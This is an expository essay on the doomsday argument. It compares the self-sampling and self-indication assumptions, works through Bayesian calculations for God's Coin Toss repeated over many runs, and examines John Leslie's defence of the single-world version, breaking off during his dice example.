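# The doomsday argument in one world and in many

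## The doomsday argument and two rules for reasoning about your own position

The doomsday argument is an inference about how long humanity will last, based on how many people have already lived. If humans settle the galaxy, people alive today will have been among the very first. If humans die out within a few centuries, people alive today will have had a fairly ordinary place in the sequence of all human births, because the population has grown so fast that a sizeable share of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. Proponents take our early position as evidence that the sequence is short.

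The astrophysicist Brandon Carter noticed this in the early 1980s but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie put the argument into print in 1989 and became its main defender. Leslie's *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct* (2010) contrasts two futures. If the species spreads across its galaxy, perhaps one human in a hundred thousand will have lived as early as you, whereas if it ends soon, roughly one in ten will have been your contemporary. Most presentations treat humanity as the only case. The argument changes if the process that produced us has happened many times, but seeing how requires understanding the single case first.

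### From an urn to a birth rank

The standard analogy is drawing a ball from an urn. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version (*The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*), two urns look alike, but one holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. A fair coin decides which urn you get. You draw a ball at random and it is number 7. The chance of drawing 7 is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the draw is 100,000 times likelier if you have the small urn. Since you began at even odds, you should now be 99.999% sure that you do.

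Now put people in place of balls. Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either humanity is short-lived (S), with N_S = 200 billion people in total, or it is long-lived (L), with N_L = 200 trillion. Your birth rank, n, is your place in the order of all human births. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

$$P(S\mid n)=\frac{P(n\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(n\mid S)\,P(S)+P(n\mid L)\,P(L)}$$

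Treat your birth rank like the number on the ball. Then P(n | S) is 1/N_S and P(n | L) is 1/N_L. With equal priors, meaning a probability of one half for each hypothesis before you consider your rank,

$$P(S\mid n)=\frac{1/N_S}{1/N_S+1/N_L}=\frac{1000}{1001}\approx 0.999$$

Odds are often easier to work with. Learning your birth rank multiplies the odds on a short-lived humanity by the population ratio, R = N_L/N_S, which is 1,000 here. The resulting rise in the probability that humanity is short-lived is called the doomsday shift.

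The argument only shifts the probabilities a person starts with, as Leslie made clear. In the two-hypothesis model, someone who starts by giving the short-lived hypothesis 5% ends at about 98%, but someone who starts at one in a thousand ends only at about even odds. Leslie's own revision was modest compared with the model's. In a newspaper article written just before his book *The End of the World* appeared in 1996, he reported that the argument, considered together with the various dangers we face, had raised his estimate of the probability of extinction within five centuries from 5% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by about thirteen.

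The shift also occurs when there are more than two hypotheses. Each total N that is at least as large as your rank is weighted by 1/N, so larger totals lose probability relative to smaller ones. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver objected that the effect is small if the prior is spread evenly over a wide range, and gave an example with totals up to 2,048 billion and a birth rank of 60 billion. Bostrom (2002), in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, replied that by their own calculation the expected total falls to 562 billion. Without the birth-rank weighting it would be about 1,050 billion, so the weighting nearly halves the expected population even under this flat and rather implausible prior.

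The papers in this debate put the number of people who have ever lived at 60 to 70 billion. The usual current figure is 117 billion, from the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, which counts births from about 190,000 BCE to 2022. That figure is uncertain. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gets about 93 billion by counting from 50,000 years ago. A re-estimate on a personal website, Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), has a median of 66 billion, mainly because its author doubts that life expectancy was as low as 10 to 12 years for most of history. The choice of figure doesn't affect the calculation above as long as n is below 200 billion, because every rank up to N_S has the same probability under a given hypothesis, so n drops out.

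The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a different version in 1993 that uses no priors. He assumed that we observe humanity at a random point in its total lifespan and concluded, with 95% confidence, that the number of births still to come is between 1/39 and 39 times the number so far. If 60 billion people have been born, this means between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more. Bostrom rejects this version because it leaves out whatever else you know. For example, someone who has just learned of a plot to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not forecast its future from its age. The Carter–Leslie form can include such knowledge in the prior, and the debate about many worlds concerns this form.

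### The self-sampling assumption and its reference class

You were not literally drawn from an urn, so setting P(n | S) to 1/N_S needs a justifying principle. Bostrom proposed the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random member of all the actually existing observers in your reference class, the set of observers from which you treat yourself as randomly drawn.

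SSA is hard to resist in simple cases. Bostrom's *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* (2002) opens with a dungeon of a hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety of the cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. You are a prisoner and cannot see the outside of your cell. Nearly everyone agrees that you should be 90% confident that it is blue. This holds even if no one shuffled the prisoners and they have lived in their cells since birth, as long as you have no clue which cell is yours.

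Leslie extends the idea across time with an example. Experimenters give emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people in a later century. You have one of the emeralds but do not know which century you live in. If every recipient bets on the later century, five thousand win and three lose. So people who live at different times can belong to the same reference class, as the doomsday argument requires.

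The choice of reference class affects the size of the shift. If most people in a long future would be so altered that they fell outside your reference class, the long-lived hypothesis would add few members to the class, and your early birth would no longer be surprising under it. Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* lists this as one of several loopholes. Leslie thought the choice mattered little. He held that we may count our remote descendants as human or not, depending on whose survival we are asking about, just as we may decide how pink a ball has to be before we count it as red. The same issue arises in deciding whether to include intelligent beings on other planets.

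Bostrom also concedes a difference between drawing from the urn and learning your birth rank. After you draw ball 7 but before you look at it, you can say how likely each number is. Nobody has ever known about wars and asteroids while having no idea whether they were the thousandth human or the sixty-billionth. Bostrom tries to construct such a position by imagining a million other species, so that you don't know your rank among all observers. The attempt fails because you would still know your rank among humans. He leaves the problem open as an objection sceptics may raise, and the rest of the debate mostly proceeds as if it had been solved.

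### The self-indication assumption and the cancellation

Under SSA, you take your existence for granted and consider only where you are in the sequence. The self-indication assumption, or SIA, treats your existence as evidence, so you weight each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies. The rationale is that a world with a thousand times as many people has a thousand times as many ways for you to be one of them.

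The effect on the doomsday argument takes two lines. Write a for either hypothesis, S or L, and N_a for its total population. SIA first reweights the priors:

$$P(a\mid \text{you exist})\propto N_a\,P(a)$$

Then your birth rank comes in as before, with probability 1/N_a:

$$P(a\mid n)\propto \frac{1}{N_a}\times N_a\,P(a)=P(a)$$

The population sizes cancel, whatever they are, and you return to your original prior. In the example with equal priors, a follower of SIA who ignored birth rank would give the long-lived hypothesis a probability of 1000/1001. Learning a rank below 200 billion brings that back to one half. The cancellation holds for any number of hypotheses, because SIA multiplies the weight of each total N by N and learning your rank divides it by N.

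Bostrom traces the history of this result. Dennis Dieks, a philosopher of physics, used something like SIA against the doomsday argument in 1992, though not very transparently. Tomas Kopf, Pavel Krtous and Don Page first showed that the two effects cancel exactly, in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994). Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have reached the same result independently in 1999. The two-line derivation above comes from *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000) by the cosmologist Ken Olum, who went on to give the fullest defence of SIA in this early literature.

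Kopf, Krtous and Page make SIA look less exotic by distinguishing the probability that a history contains a huge number of people from the probability that you find yourself in such a history. The second is higher because a populous history has more people who could find themselves in it. Learning that you were born early lowers the second probability to exactly the first. On their account, the doomsday argument mistakenly applies this correction to an ordinary estimate of humanity's prospects, which is already a probability of the first kind.

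Dieks (2005) argues in *Reasoning About the Future* that the same cancellation follows without SIA. He says our ordinary estimates of extinction risk already reflect our knowledge of the date. If you forgot the date, your confidence in a long future should change drastically, since you might already be living well into it. Relearning the date would undo that change. Someone who starts from the ordinary estimate and then lowers their confidence in a long future because they were born early has therefore counted the date twice.

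Bostrom and Leslie both reject SIA. Bostrom's main reason is that it favours populous universes even when no birth rank is available to cancel the effect.

### God's Coin Toss

Extinction is a poor test case for comparing the rules because nobody knows the right prior. In *Reasoning about doom*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains that the usual formulations of the doomsday argument have so many problems that his students hardly get to the general questions about priors he wants to raise. A coin removes one of those problems because its probability of heads is a known chance fixed by an accepted theory, not a guess about which theory is true.

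In an example that Olum takes from Leslie and Bostrom and calls God's Coin Toss, God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or communicate with anyone else, and everybody knows the set-up. You find that you are in one of rooms 1 to 10. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads? Heads corresponds to a short-lived humanity, tails to a long-lived one, and the room number to the birth rank, with R equal to 100.

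Under SSA, you start with a probability of one half for heads, because the coin is fair. You were certain to be in rooms 1 to 10 if it fell heads, but had only a 1/100 chance of being there if it fell tails, since those rooms hold ten people in a thousand. Bayes' rule then gives heads a probability of 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.990. Under SIA, you start by weighting each outcome by its population, which gives heads a probability of 10/1010. Learning that you are in rooms 1 to 10 multiplies the odds on heads by 100, which brings the probability back to 0.5. Olum gets the same figure more quickly by counting ten ways to be in rooms 1 to 10 with the coin heads and ten with the coin tails.

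| Probability of heads | Before you see the room number | After you learn it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA without SIA | 0.5 | 0.990 |
| SSA with SIA | 0.0099 | 0.5 |

Refusing both rules and answering one half throughout, because the coin is fair, is incoherent, as Bostrom shows with a smaller example of one room or two. Before you look, you know that a room number above 10 would prove tails. If one possible discovery would raise your confidence in tails, the other must lower it. So learning that you are in rooms 1 to 10 must raise your confidence in heads, whatever it was before. If that confidence starts at one half, it must finish above one half, and to finish at one half it must start below. Both camps accept Bayes' rule and agree that the room number favours heads by a factor of 100. They disagree about the starting value, which is how confident in heads a person should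 be when they know only that they exist and how the experiment works.

So far we have considered one toss, which creates one group of people. A run is a single performance of the process that creates observers, and there may have been many. Other civilisations, some short-lived and some long-lived, may have arisen elsewhere in our universe. If the universe is infinite, the same history may have occurred in distant regions with different endings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in its own branch of reality, so a coin that depended on such an event would land both ways, with ten people in one branch and a thousand in another. What should you believe if you are in one of rooms 1 to 10 and God has tossed the coin many times?

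## How the answer changes as the number of runs grows

Under SSA, the answer depends on how many times God tosses the coin. If the reference class contains everyone created in every run, a person in one of rooms 1 to 10 should give heads a probability of 0.990 after one toss, 0.579 after ten, and 0.505 after a hundred.

God makes K independent tosses of a fair coin, creating ten people for each heads and a thousand for each tails, as before. You know K but not how the tosses landed. You find that you are in one of rooms 1 to 10, and you ask how the coin landed in your own run.

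### The calculation for K tosses

Let h be the number of heads and t the number of tails, so that h + t = K. There are then 10h + 1,000t people, of whom 10h are in heads runs. SSA treats you as a random member of the whole group, so your chance of being in a heads run is

$$\frac{10h}{10h+1000t}=\frac{h}{h+100t}$$

Every run has ten people in rooms 1 to 10, whichever way its coin landed, so K runs have 10K such people. Your chance of being one of them is K/(h + 100t).

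Since you don't know h, you average each expression over all the possible results, weighting each result by its probability under fair tosses. Writing E[ ] for that average, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{heads}\mid \text{rooms 1 to 10})=\frac{E\left[\dfrac{h}{h+100t}\right]}{E\left[\dfrac{K}{h+100t}\right]}$$

If you knew h and t, the answer would be h/K, the share of runs that landed heads, and the population ratio wouldn't matter. The doomsday shift comes entirely from averaging over results you don't know.

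With two tosses, there is a 1/4 probability that both coins land heads, in which case all twenty people are in heads runs. There is a 1/2 probability that the coins differ, in which case 10 of the 1,010 people are in the heads run. There is a 1/4 probability that both land tails, in which case nobody is in a heads run. So before you look at your door, your probability of being in a heads run is 1/4 + 1/2 × 10/1010, or 0.255. Seeing your room number multiplies the odds that you are in a heads run by 100, as it does with a single toss. The odds rise from 0.342 to 34.2, which is a probability of 0.972.

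| Number of tosses, K | Probability that your run was heads, before you see the room number | After you learn it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.255 | 0.972 |
| 3 | 0.134 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.044 | 0.823 |
| 10 | 0.0136 | 0.579 |
| 20 | 0.0110 | 0.528 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.505 |
| Limit | 0.0099 | 0.500 |

In every row, the room number multiplies the odds by 100, and only the starting value changes. With one toss, that value is 0.5 under SSA and 0.0099 under SIA. As the number of runs grows, SSA's starting value approaches SIA's, so their final answers converge too.

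### Why the shift fades, and how many runs it takes

SSA gives every sequence of tosses the same probability, however many people the sequence creates. Two heads are as likely as two tails, although two heads create twenty people and two tails create two thousand. A follower of SSA therefore gives a lot of weight to the possibility that all the coins landed heads, in which case everybody is in a heads run. When there are only a few tosses, a single tails puts most people in a tails run, because it creates as many people as a hundred heads runs. With two tosses, the all-heads result contributes 0.250 of the starting value of 0.255.

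The chance that all K coins landed heads is 1/2^K. Apart from that case, a typical result is a mixture in which roughly one person in R is in a heads run, where R is the population ratio. So for large K the starting probability of heads is about 1/2^K + 1/R, and multiplying by R for the room number gives

$$\text{odds on heads}\approx 1+\frac{R}{2^K}$$

The shift is large while 2^K is smaller than R, where K is the number of runs and R is the ratio of the long-lived population to the short-lived one, and it fades once 2^K far exceeds R. If R is a billion, the turning point is near K = 30, because 2^30 is just over a billion. A fuller calculation gives a probability of heads of 0.999 at 20 runs, 0.667 at 30 and 0.513 at 40. Doubling R moves the turning point by only one run, so even with an enormous ratio the shift fades after a few dozen independent runs.

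The approximation leaves out a smaller effect. Results with very few tails, such as nine heads and one tails, also have small populations, so SSA overweights them just as it overweights all heads. That is why the answer is 0.579 rather than about 0.52 when K is 10 and R is 100. The leftover excess is about 1/(2K) when R is large, so it shrinks more slowly than the all-heads effect as K grows, but it is small once K is in the dozens.

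*How to Select Observers* (Garisto, 2020) gives the general version of the formula. In its example, prisons differ in their share of small cellblocks, and a prisoner with a low cell number must decide what to conclude about his own block. If he knows the share, his cell number causes no shift. If he knows only that the share lies within a narrow range, the shift grows with the square of the range's width. Independent tosses fit this pattern, because the share of heads among K tosses approaches one half as K grows.

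More runs are needed when the known chance of a short-lived run is higher than a fair coin's one half. If that chance is 0.9, the probability that every run is short-lived falls below one in a thousand only after 66 runs. If it is 0.99, this takes about 690 runs. As the number of runs grows, the shift disappears and the answer approaches the known chance, which in these cases is 0.9 or 0.99 instead of one half.

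### The two steps when there are many runs

With a great many fair tosses, about half the runs are heads. For every ten people in a heads run there are a thousand in a tails run, so before you look at your door you should be 0.990 confident that you are in a tails run. If you then learn that your room is between 1 and 10, your probability of heads returns to one half, because equal numbers of people in the two kinds of run have those rooms.

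Olum shows that even Leslie's way of reasoning gives no doomsday prediction when God repeats the toss many times. Before you see your room number, you expect to be in a large set of rooms. Seeing a low number then makes a small set and a large set equally likely.

Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, does the same for civilisations. Suppose you know that there are a million small civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million large ones of 200 trillion each, and that humanity is one of them. You first estimate the chance that humanity is small from the dangers it faces, say 5%. Since you are a random member of all these populations, you were a thousand times likelier to be human if humanity is large, so the fact that you are human lowers the estimate to about 0.005%. But you are also among the first 200 billion humans, which favours small by the same factor and returns the estimate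 to 5%.

In this example, unlike the coin example, the starting estimate for humanity can differ from the share of small civilisations, which is one half. Someone with particular reasons for optimism about our species can keep them, because only the extra pessimism from birth rank disappears.

Human lives are a more familiar example of many runs. Korb and Oliver objected that the doomsday argument should make you expect to die very soon after first hearing of it, because if you lived much longer, this would be an unusually early moment among all those at which you know of the argument. Bostrom replies partly that your prior chance of dying in the next half hour is tiny, and partly that you know of billions of other people and roughly how long they live. That knowledge cancels the shift towards expecting an early death, just as knowledge of the other civilisations cancels the shift towards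 expecting early extinction. Your present moment is more likely to belong to a long life, because long lives contain more moments, and this offsets the low probability of being so early in it.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The results so far assume SSA, a reference class that includes everyone in every run, and independent tosses. The table below shows how changing one of these assumptions affects the probability of heads for someone in rooms 1 to 10.

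| Assumptions | K = 1 | K = 10 | Very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, everyone in all runs, independent tosses | 0.990 | 0.579 | 0.5 |
| SIA instead of SSA | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the people in your own run in the reference class | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| One toss shared by all the runs | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

SIA multiplies the probability of each result by the number of people it creates, 10h + 1,000t. SSA divides by the same number to get your chance of being in a particular kind of room. The two factors cancel inside each average, so the answer is the average of 10h divided by 10K, which is one half no matter how many times (K) God tossed the coin.

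If you count only the people in your own run, the answer stays at 0.990, the same as for a single toss, even if there are a billion other runs.

An example from Garisto helps show what this reasoning assumes. A prison has one cellblock with two cells and one with six. A prisoner who learns he is in cell 2 should think it equally likely that he is in either block, since each has exactly one cell 2. Now suppose a warden chooses a block at random, then chooses a prisoner from it at random, and learns only that his cell number is 1 or 2. She should be 75% confident that she chose the small block, because she was certain to get such a prisoner there and had only a one-in-three chance in the large one. If she had instead chosen a prisoner at random from a cafeteria where both blocks were eating, the probability would be 50%. Counting only your own run amounts to assuming that something like the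 warden first chose a run and then chose you from it, but God's procedure doesn't include choosing a run.

The narrow class also gives an odd answer when nobody doubts what exists. Olum writes that he, Leslie and Bostrom all agree that someone in a low-numbered room has a one-half chance of being in the small set if God skips the toss and creates both sets of rooms. Someone who starts with an even chance of being in either set, and then counts only the people in their own, would put that chance at 0.990, even though half the people in low-numbered rooms are in the large set.

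**A shared toss.** Suppose God tosses one coin and uses the result for all K runs, creating 10K people on heads and 1,000K on tails. Both populations grow by the same factor, so the chance that you are in one of rooms 1 to 10 is the same as with a single run: 1 if the coin landed heads and 1/100 if it landed tails. If you are in one of those rooms, SSA therefore gives heads a probability of 0.990 for every K.

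For civilisations, a shared toss would be a fact that decides all their fates at once, such as whether physics permits a weapon that every technological species soon discovers and none survives. The statistician Radford Neal argues in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) that a doomsday argument whose reference class is all intelligent observers needs uncertainty about the time of extinction that our species shares with others. A local accident, such as an asteroid, is more like a separate toss.

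You would have to be very sure that the runs are independent before their number could remove the shift. Suppose there are very many runs, and you give a probability s to the possibility that one coin controls them all. The starting probability of heads is then about s/2 + 1/R, and the room number multiplies this by R. The odds on heads come out at roughly

$$1+\frac{sR}{2}$$

With R equal to 100, a 1% suspicion that the runs share a coin raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.600, and a 10% suspicion raises it to 0.862. With R equal to a billion, a one-in-a-million suspicion raises it to 0.998. This happens because few people live under a single shared heads, and SSA does not lower a hypothesis's probability for having few people in it. An unknown survival rate common to all the runs has a similar effect, because it also makes their outcomes correlated.

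### How wide the reference class has to be

Repeated tosses are not strictly necessary for SSA to approach SIA. It is enough that many other observers exist who belong to your reference class and whose number does not depend on your coin. Go back to a single toss and add M bystanders who exist either way. Your chance of being in one of rooms 1 to 10 is 10/(10 + M) if the coin landed heads and 10/(1,000 + M) if it landed tails, so the odds on heads are

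$$\frac{1000+M}{10+M}$$

With no bystanders, the odds of heads are 100 to 1, as before. With a thousand bystanders the probability of heads is 0.664, and with a hundred thousand it is 0.502, because the thousand people whom tails would create hardly matter when you might have been any of a hundred thousand others. In the repeated experiment, the people in the other runs are the bystanders.

Neal reached this result through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday with a drug and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, SIA gives heads a probability of one third, because tails produces twice as many awakenings. SSA gives one half if the reference class contains only Beauty's own awakenings.

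Neal adds a Prince, who sleeps in the same room and wakes on both days however the coin lands, also without any memory of an earlier awakening. If he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too, he should give heads a probability of one third, since she was certain to be awake if the coin landed tails and had only an even chance if it landed heads. Beauty has the same information and can talk to him, yet with her narrow reference class she still says one half. Neal concludes that companions who share their information have to share a reference class. If the class contains both their awakenings, both arrive at 2/5. If it also contains N awakenings that happen regardless of the coin, Beauty's probability of heads is

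$$\frac{\frac{1}{N+3}}{\frac{1}{N+3}+\frac{2}{N+4}}$$

which is 0.335 for N = 100 and approaches one third as N grows. A short note on a personal wiki, by IssaRice, in *Self-sampling assumption with large reference class in sleeping beauty*, derives the same limit without the Prince.

Neal takes this as a reason to reject SSA altogether, since any answer other than one third depends on an arbitrary choice of reference class. He prefers to condition on the fact that somebody with exactly your memories exists, which generally gives the same results as SIA. But a defender of SSA can accept the calculation and conclude only that SSA needs a wide reference class. The doomsday argument for humanity then depends on how many other observers exist and on whether their numbers are correlated with ours.

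The most recent treatment, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman's *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), appears to disagree. It argues that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. It conditions on both the fact that a person with all of your characteristics exists and the fact that a random selection from the reference class picks that person. For *Homo sapiens*, with N people in total, this gives a factor of 1/N and hence the usual doomsday shift. If the class is the whole genus *Homo*, the factor becomes f/N, where f is the fraction of the genus that belongs to our species. The paper interprets this as the same evidence about N, plus further evidence about f.

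Whether the shift survives depends on how f and N are related. If the rest of the class grows in proportion to our own species, as it would under a shared toss, f stays the same and the factor of 1/N remains. If the other members instead number M whatever happens to us, f is N/(N + M). Multiplying f by 1/N then gives 1/(N + M), which hardly changes with N when M is very large, so the shift almost disappears. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that links of this kind between unknown quantities are normal in their method and can change the conclusions, so their result fits the calculations above once the independence of the runs is made explicit. Most of the problem is settling how the other populations vary with ours, and once that is settled, the choice of class doesn't matter.

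They also find that the shift disappears if the class is too small. If the class contains only you, the factor of 1/N disappears and the results resemble those of SIA. In God's Coin Toss, the shift also disappears if you count only people in rooms 1 to 10, because learning that you are in one of those rooms gives you no new information. So SSA produces the full shift when the class includes everyone who depends on your coin and few people who don't.

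*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, published in *Synthese*, argues that any view other than SIA must accept the doomsday argument. SSA with everyone in the reference class does produce the doomsday shift for a single run, but with many independent runs and a known chance it gives one half without any help from SIA. A follower of SSA is therefore committed to the shift only in certain kinds of world, and their beliefs about humanity's future must depend on their beliefs about the number of other civilisations.

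Bostrom accepts that consequence. He requires that when we apply SSA there be no "outsiders", meaning beings who belong in the reference class but whom the reasoning ignores. A doomsday argument that counts only humans breaks this rule if we know that other civilisations exist and what fraction of them are small, and Bostrom says its answer is then incorrect. Leslie rejects the requirement and would still apply the argument to the human race alone.

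## Leslie's defence of the single-world argument

Leslie accepts that the doomsday shift disappears if God tosses the coin many times independently. He denies that anything follows from this about a world in which God tosses it once. He defends treating the two cases differently in *The End of the World* and in his early-1990s replies to critics, starting with a claim about people who might have existed but don't.

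### Why one toss differs from a thousand

Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, reports Leslie's reasoning with a smaller version of the coin toss. One result creates ten people and the other creates one, and you know that a toss created you. If a machine has tossed the coin a thousand times, about 5,000 people belong to groups of ten and about 500 are alone. Leslie agrees that you should then be about 91% confident that you belong to a group of ten, because all 5,500 people exist and you could be any of them.

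If the machine has tossed the coin only once, there is only one group. The people whom the other result would have created don't exist, and nobody can observe their own nonexistence. So on Leslie's view your existence gives you no reason to favour the result that creates more people, and you should still give the two results even odds. When you then learn that you came early, nothing offsets the shift towards the result that creates fewer people.

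The weak point is the step from "you could not have observed the alternative" to "your existence is no evidence". A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed his own death, yet his survival is good evidence that the marksmen meant to miss. Leslie himself uses this example in writing about the fine-tuning of the universe. He could answer that the prisoner existed before the shots and stood to lose something, whereas people who are never born do not exist to lose anything. That may be right, but it adds a premise about existence that followers of SIA reject.

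Mark Greenberg, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 1999, attacks the same step with the example of an urn that holds either ten balls or a hundred, from which you draw number 3. If a small urn would contain balls 1 to 10, you are ten times as likely to draw number 3 from it as from the full urn. But if a small urn could contain any ten of the hundred balls, the chance of drawing number 3 is 1/10 × 1/10, the same 1/100 as from the full urn, so the draw is no evidence of the urn's size. Greenberg argues that the doomsday argument works only if you were certain to have a place in the short history. You had no such certainty if you could have had any birth rank in a history of trillions. You would have been certain of a place if the same 100 billion people came first in either history, but then you could not have been born later, and your early birth was equally certain on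 both hypotheses.

Leslie replies that the only relevant probability is that of finding yourself in the twentieth century, given that you were born human. This avoids the dilemma because he takes your birth for granted under each hypothesis and asks only about your position. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) works the same way. But SSA is the rule he set out to defend, so his reply will not persuade anyone who doubts that assumption.

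### The bets that Leslie sets aside

Bostrom tested the position with a betting game. Experimenters put 303 volunteers to sleep and place them in four buildings of a hundred floors each, with one volunteer on every floor of three buildings and one on each of the first three floors of the fourth. They roll a four-sided die to choose a building and wake everyone in it. You wake and learn that you are on the second floor. Every building has a sleeper on that floor and three of the four buildings are full, so it seems you should be 75% confident that yours is full. If you instead start at 75% and then apply the doomsday calculation, noting that only three in a hundred occupants of a full building are on the first three floors, you get 8%.

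The experimenter now offers you $100 if you are in the three-person building, in return for $1,000 if you are in a full one. At 8% the bet looks slightly profitable. But over four days on which the die picks each building once, the experimenter pays $300 and collects $9,000 from people on the lowest three floors who accept. (Bostrom's text prints the terms the other way round, but only these terms produce the $8,700 profit he reports.)

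Leslie seems to have accepted the game as a model of our situation, provided the experimenters run it only once. Olum quotes his reason from page 228 of the book, where Leslie rejects the intuition that we should estimate probabilities by asking "what bets would maximize winnings when the experiment was repeated infinitely many times".

There is an argument for this proviso. Repeating an experiment normally gives you more data about the same situation, but when the experiment creates observers, repeating it also changes the number of observers you could be. Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, the answer for God's Coin Toss moves from 0.990 with one toss to 0.5 with very many, so someone who accepts the single-case figure can consistently hold that the long-run figure doesn't apply to a single toss. Bostrom agrees that the proviso is less ad hoc than it looks.

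But the second run adds little in the case of the four buildings, because the sleepers and the billions of people outside the experiment exist whichever building the die selects. Bostrom concludes that Leslie picked out the wrong feature, since repetition is only one way of supplying bystanders.

Leslie himself counts winners and losers, provided they are all actual people. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) imagines a universe that will produce 100,000 technological civilisations of roughly equal size. If everybody believed that they lived in the earliest one, only about one person in 100,000 would be right. In a single God's Coin Toss, with ten people on heads and a thousand on tails, the people in rooms 1 to 10 either all win a bet on heads or all lose it, so counting winners in the actual world doesn't determine how confident they should be beforehand. You have to average over the two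 possible results, and there is more than one way to do that. If you average the number of people in those rooms, you get ten for heads and ten for tails, so the probability of heads is one half. If you average their share of the population, which is all of it on heads and a hundredth on tails, you get Leslie's 0.990.

So his figure is right for somebody who gives each possible history the same weight however many people it contains. That preference is coherent, but it can't come from the principle that only actual people count, since it depends on comparing two histories, at most one of which is actual. Greenberg found the same gap when he debated Leslie in public. Leslie answered that only history as it really unfolds matters, but Bayes' rule requires the probability of your position under each rival history.

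In another of Bostrom's cases, the bet takes place only once, so Leslie can't dismiss it as a repetition. The coin again creates ten people or one, but now there is also a bookmaker who exists either way. He offers everyone the coin has created a bet, at slightly better than even odds, that they are the only person it created. Someone who follows Leslie thinks the chance of this is one half and accepts. The bookmaker wins ten stakes if there are ten people and loses slightly more than one stake if there is one. He knows that the coin is fair, so he expects a profit too. It would be strange if two parties with the same information and principles could both expect to gain from betting against each other.

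Bostrom's solution is to include the bookmaker in the reference class. He is one of two people if the coin created one person and one of eleven if it created ten, so his being the bookmaker favours the small group. By the same reasoning, the people the coin created should lean towards the large group, and both sides agree that 20 to 11 on the large group is a fair price.

Leslie can't use this solution because he rejects Bostrom's rule that the reasoning must include outsiders. In a note to *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom suspects that Leslie rejects it because he thinks we may choose our reference class to suit our question. Rejecting the rule also fits badly with what Leslie concedes about repeated tosses. The people created by the other 999 tosses are outsiders to your own group, just as members of an alien civilisation are. If those people remove the shift,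 it is hard to see why aliens, in known proportions, would not.

### The dog that bites

In his 1992 reply to Dieks, Leslie thought that Dieks's cancellation would make your date of birth useless as evidence, although an early birth is far likelier if the species is short-lived. He compared this to being bitten by a dog and concluding nothing about whether the dog habitually bites.

Leslie added an example from astronomy. L. S. Marochnik had proposed that planets, and therefore observers, are likely only in a narrow band of our galaxy, where a density wave moves at about the same speed as the stars. We do live in that band, which ought to support his theory. Yet on Dieks's reasoning, a galaxy with observers everywhere would give us so many more chances to exist that our position in the band would favour neither view.

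McCutcheon, who defends Carter's own form of the argument in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, points out that both examples concern something general. A bite is evidence about how often this dog bites. Marochnik's theory, if true, holds for every galaxy of the relevant kind. Suppose instead we knew that half of all galaxies have planets only in the band and the other half have them everywhere. Finding ourselves in the band would then give us no reason to think that ours is a restricted galaxy, because the two kinds would contain the same number of observers in the band.

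Olum agrees about the mixed galaxies and applies the same cancellation to rival theories, but admits how counterintuitive it is to deny a theory credit for a correct prediction. Leslie's intuition is strongest here, where we are unsure which theory is true. It gives much less support to shifting the probabilities of heads and tails for a coin that everyone knows to be fair.

### A future that nothing has settled

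Leslie came close to making this distinction himself, but he made it in terms of determinism. He wrote that there is always a fact about how many names an urn contains, even when nobody knows it. But the world may be "radically indeterministic", in which case there is not yet a comparable fact about how long the human race will last. He accepted that the doomsday argument needs such a fact "in order to run smoothly".

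Leslie uses "radically" to mean that the future is open in a stronger sense than being undetermined by the past. Even if the past doesn't fix whether an event will happen, it can already be true that it will. If the total number of humans is already a fact, you can treat yourself as a random draw from a complete list and ask where in it you should expect to be. There is no such list if nothing has settled whether the total will be 200 billion or 200 trillion.

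Olum suspects that the concession reflects a practical difficulty, which he illustrates by trying to design an experiment that justifies the doomsday calculation. An experimenter guarantees you a room and wants you to have an equal chance of being in each room that will end up occupied. She must fill rooms 1 to 10 first. Then someone tosses a coin, and she fills another 990 rooms if it lands tails. To give you an equal chance of each room, she has to put you in the first ten with certainty if the coin is going to land heads, and with probability 1/100 if it is going to land tails. She could do this if the coin were deterministic and she had calculated the result in advance. She could not do it with a truly undetermined coin, because she would have to decide whether to put you in the first ten before the result was determined.

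### Fair dice and loaded dice

Leslie uses a dice example around page 244 to work out the consequences. You find yourself in a small room that holds as many people as will have been born in the real world before 2150. A big room has space for ninety thousand times as many. God throws two radically indeterministic dice and fills the big room unless they land double six, so double six stands for early extinction.

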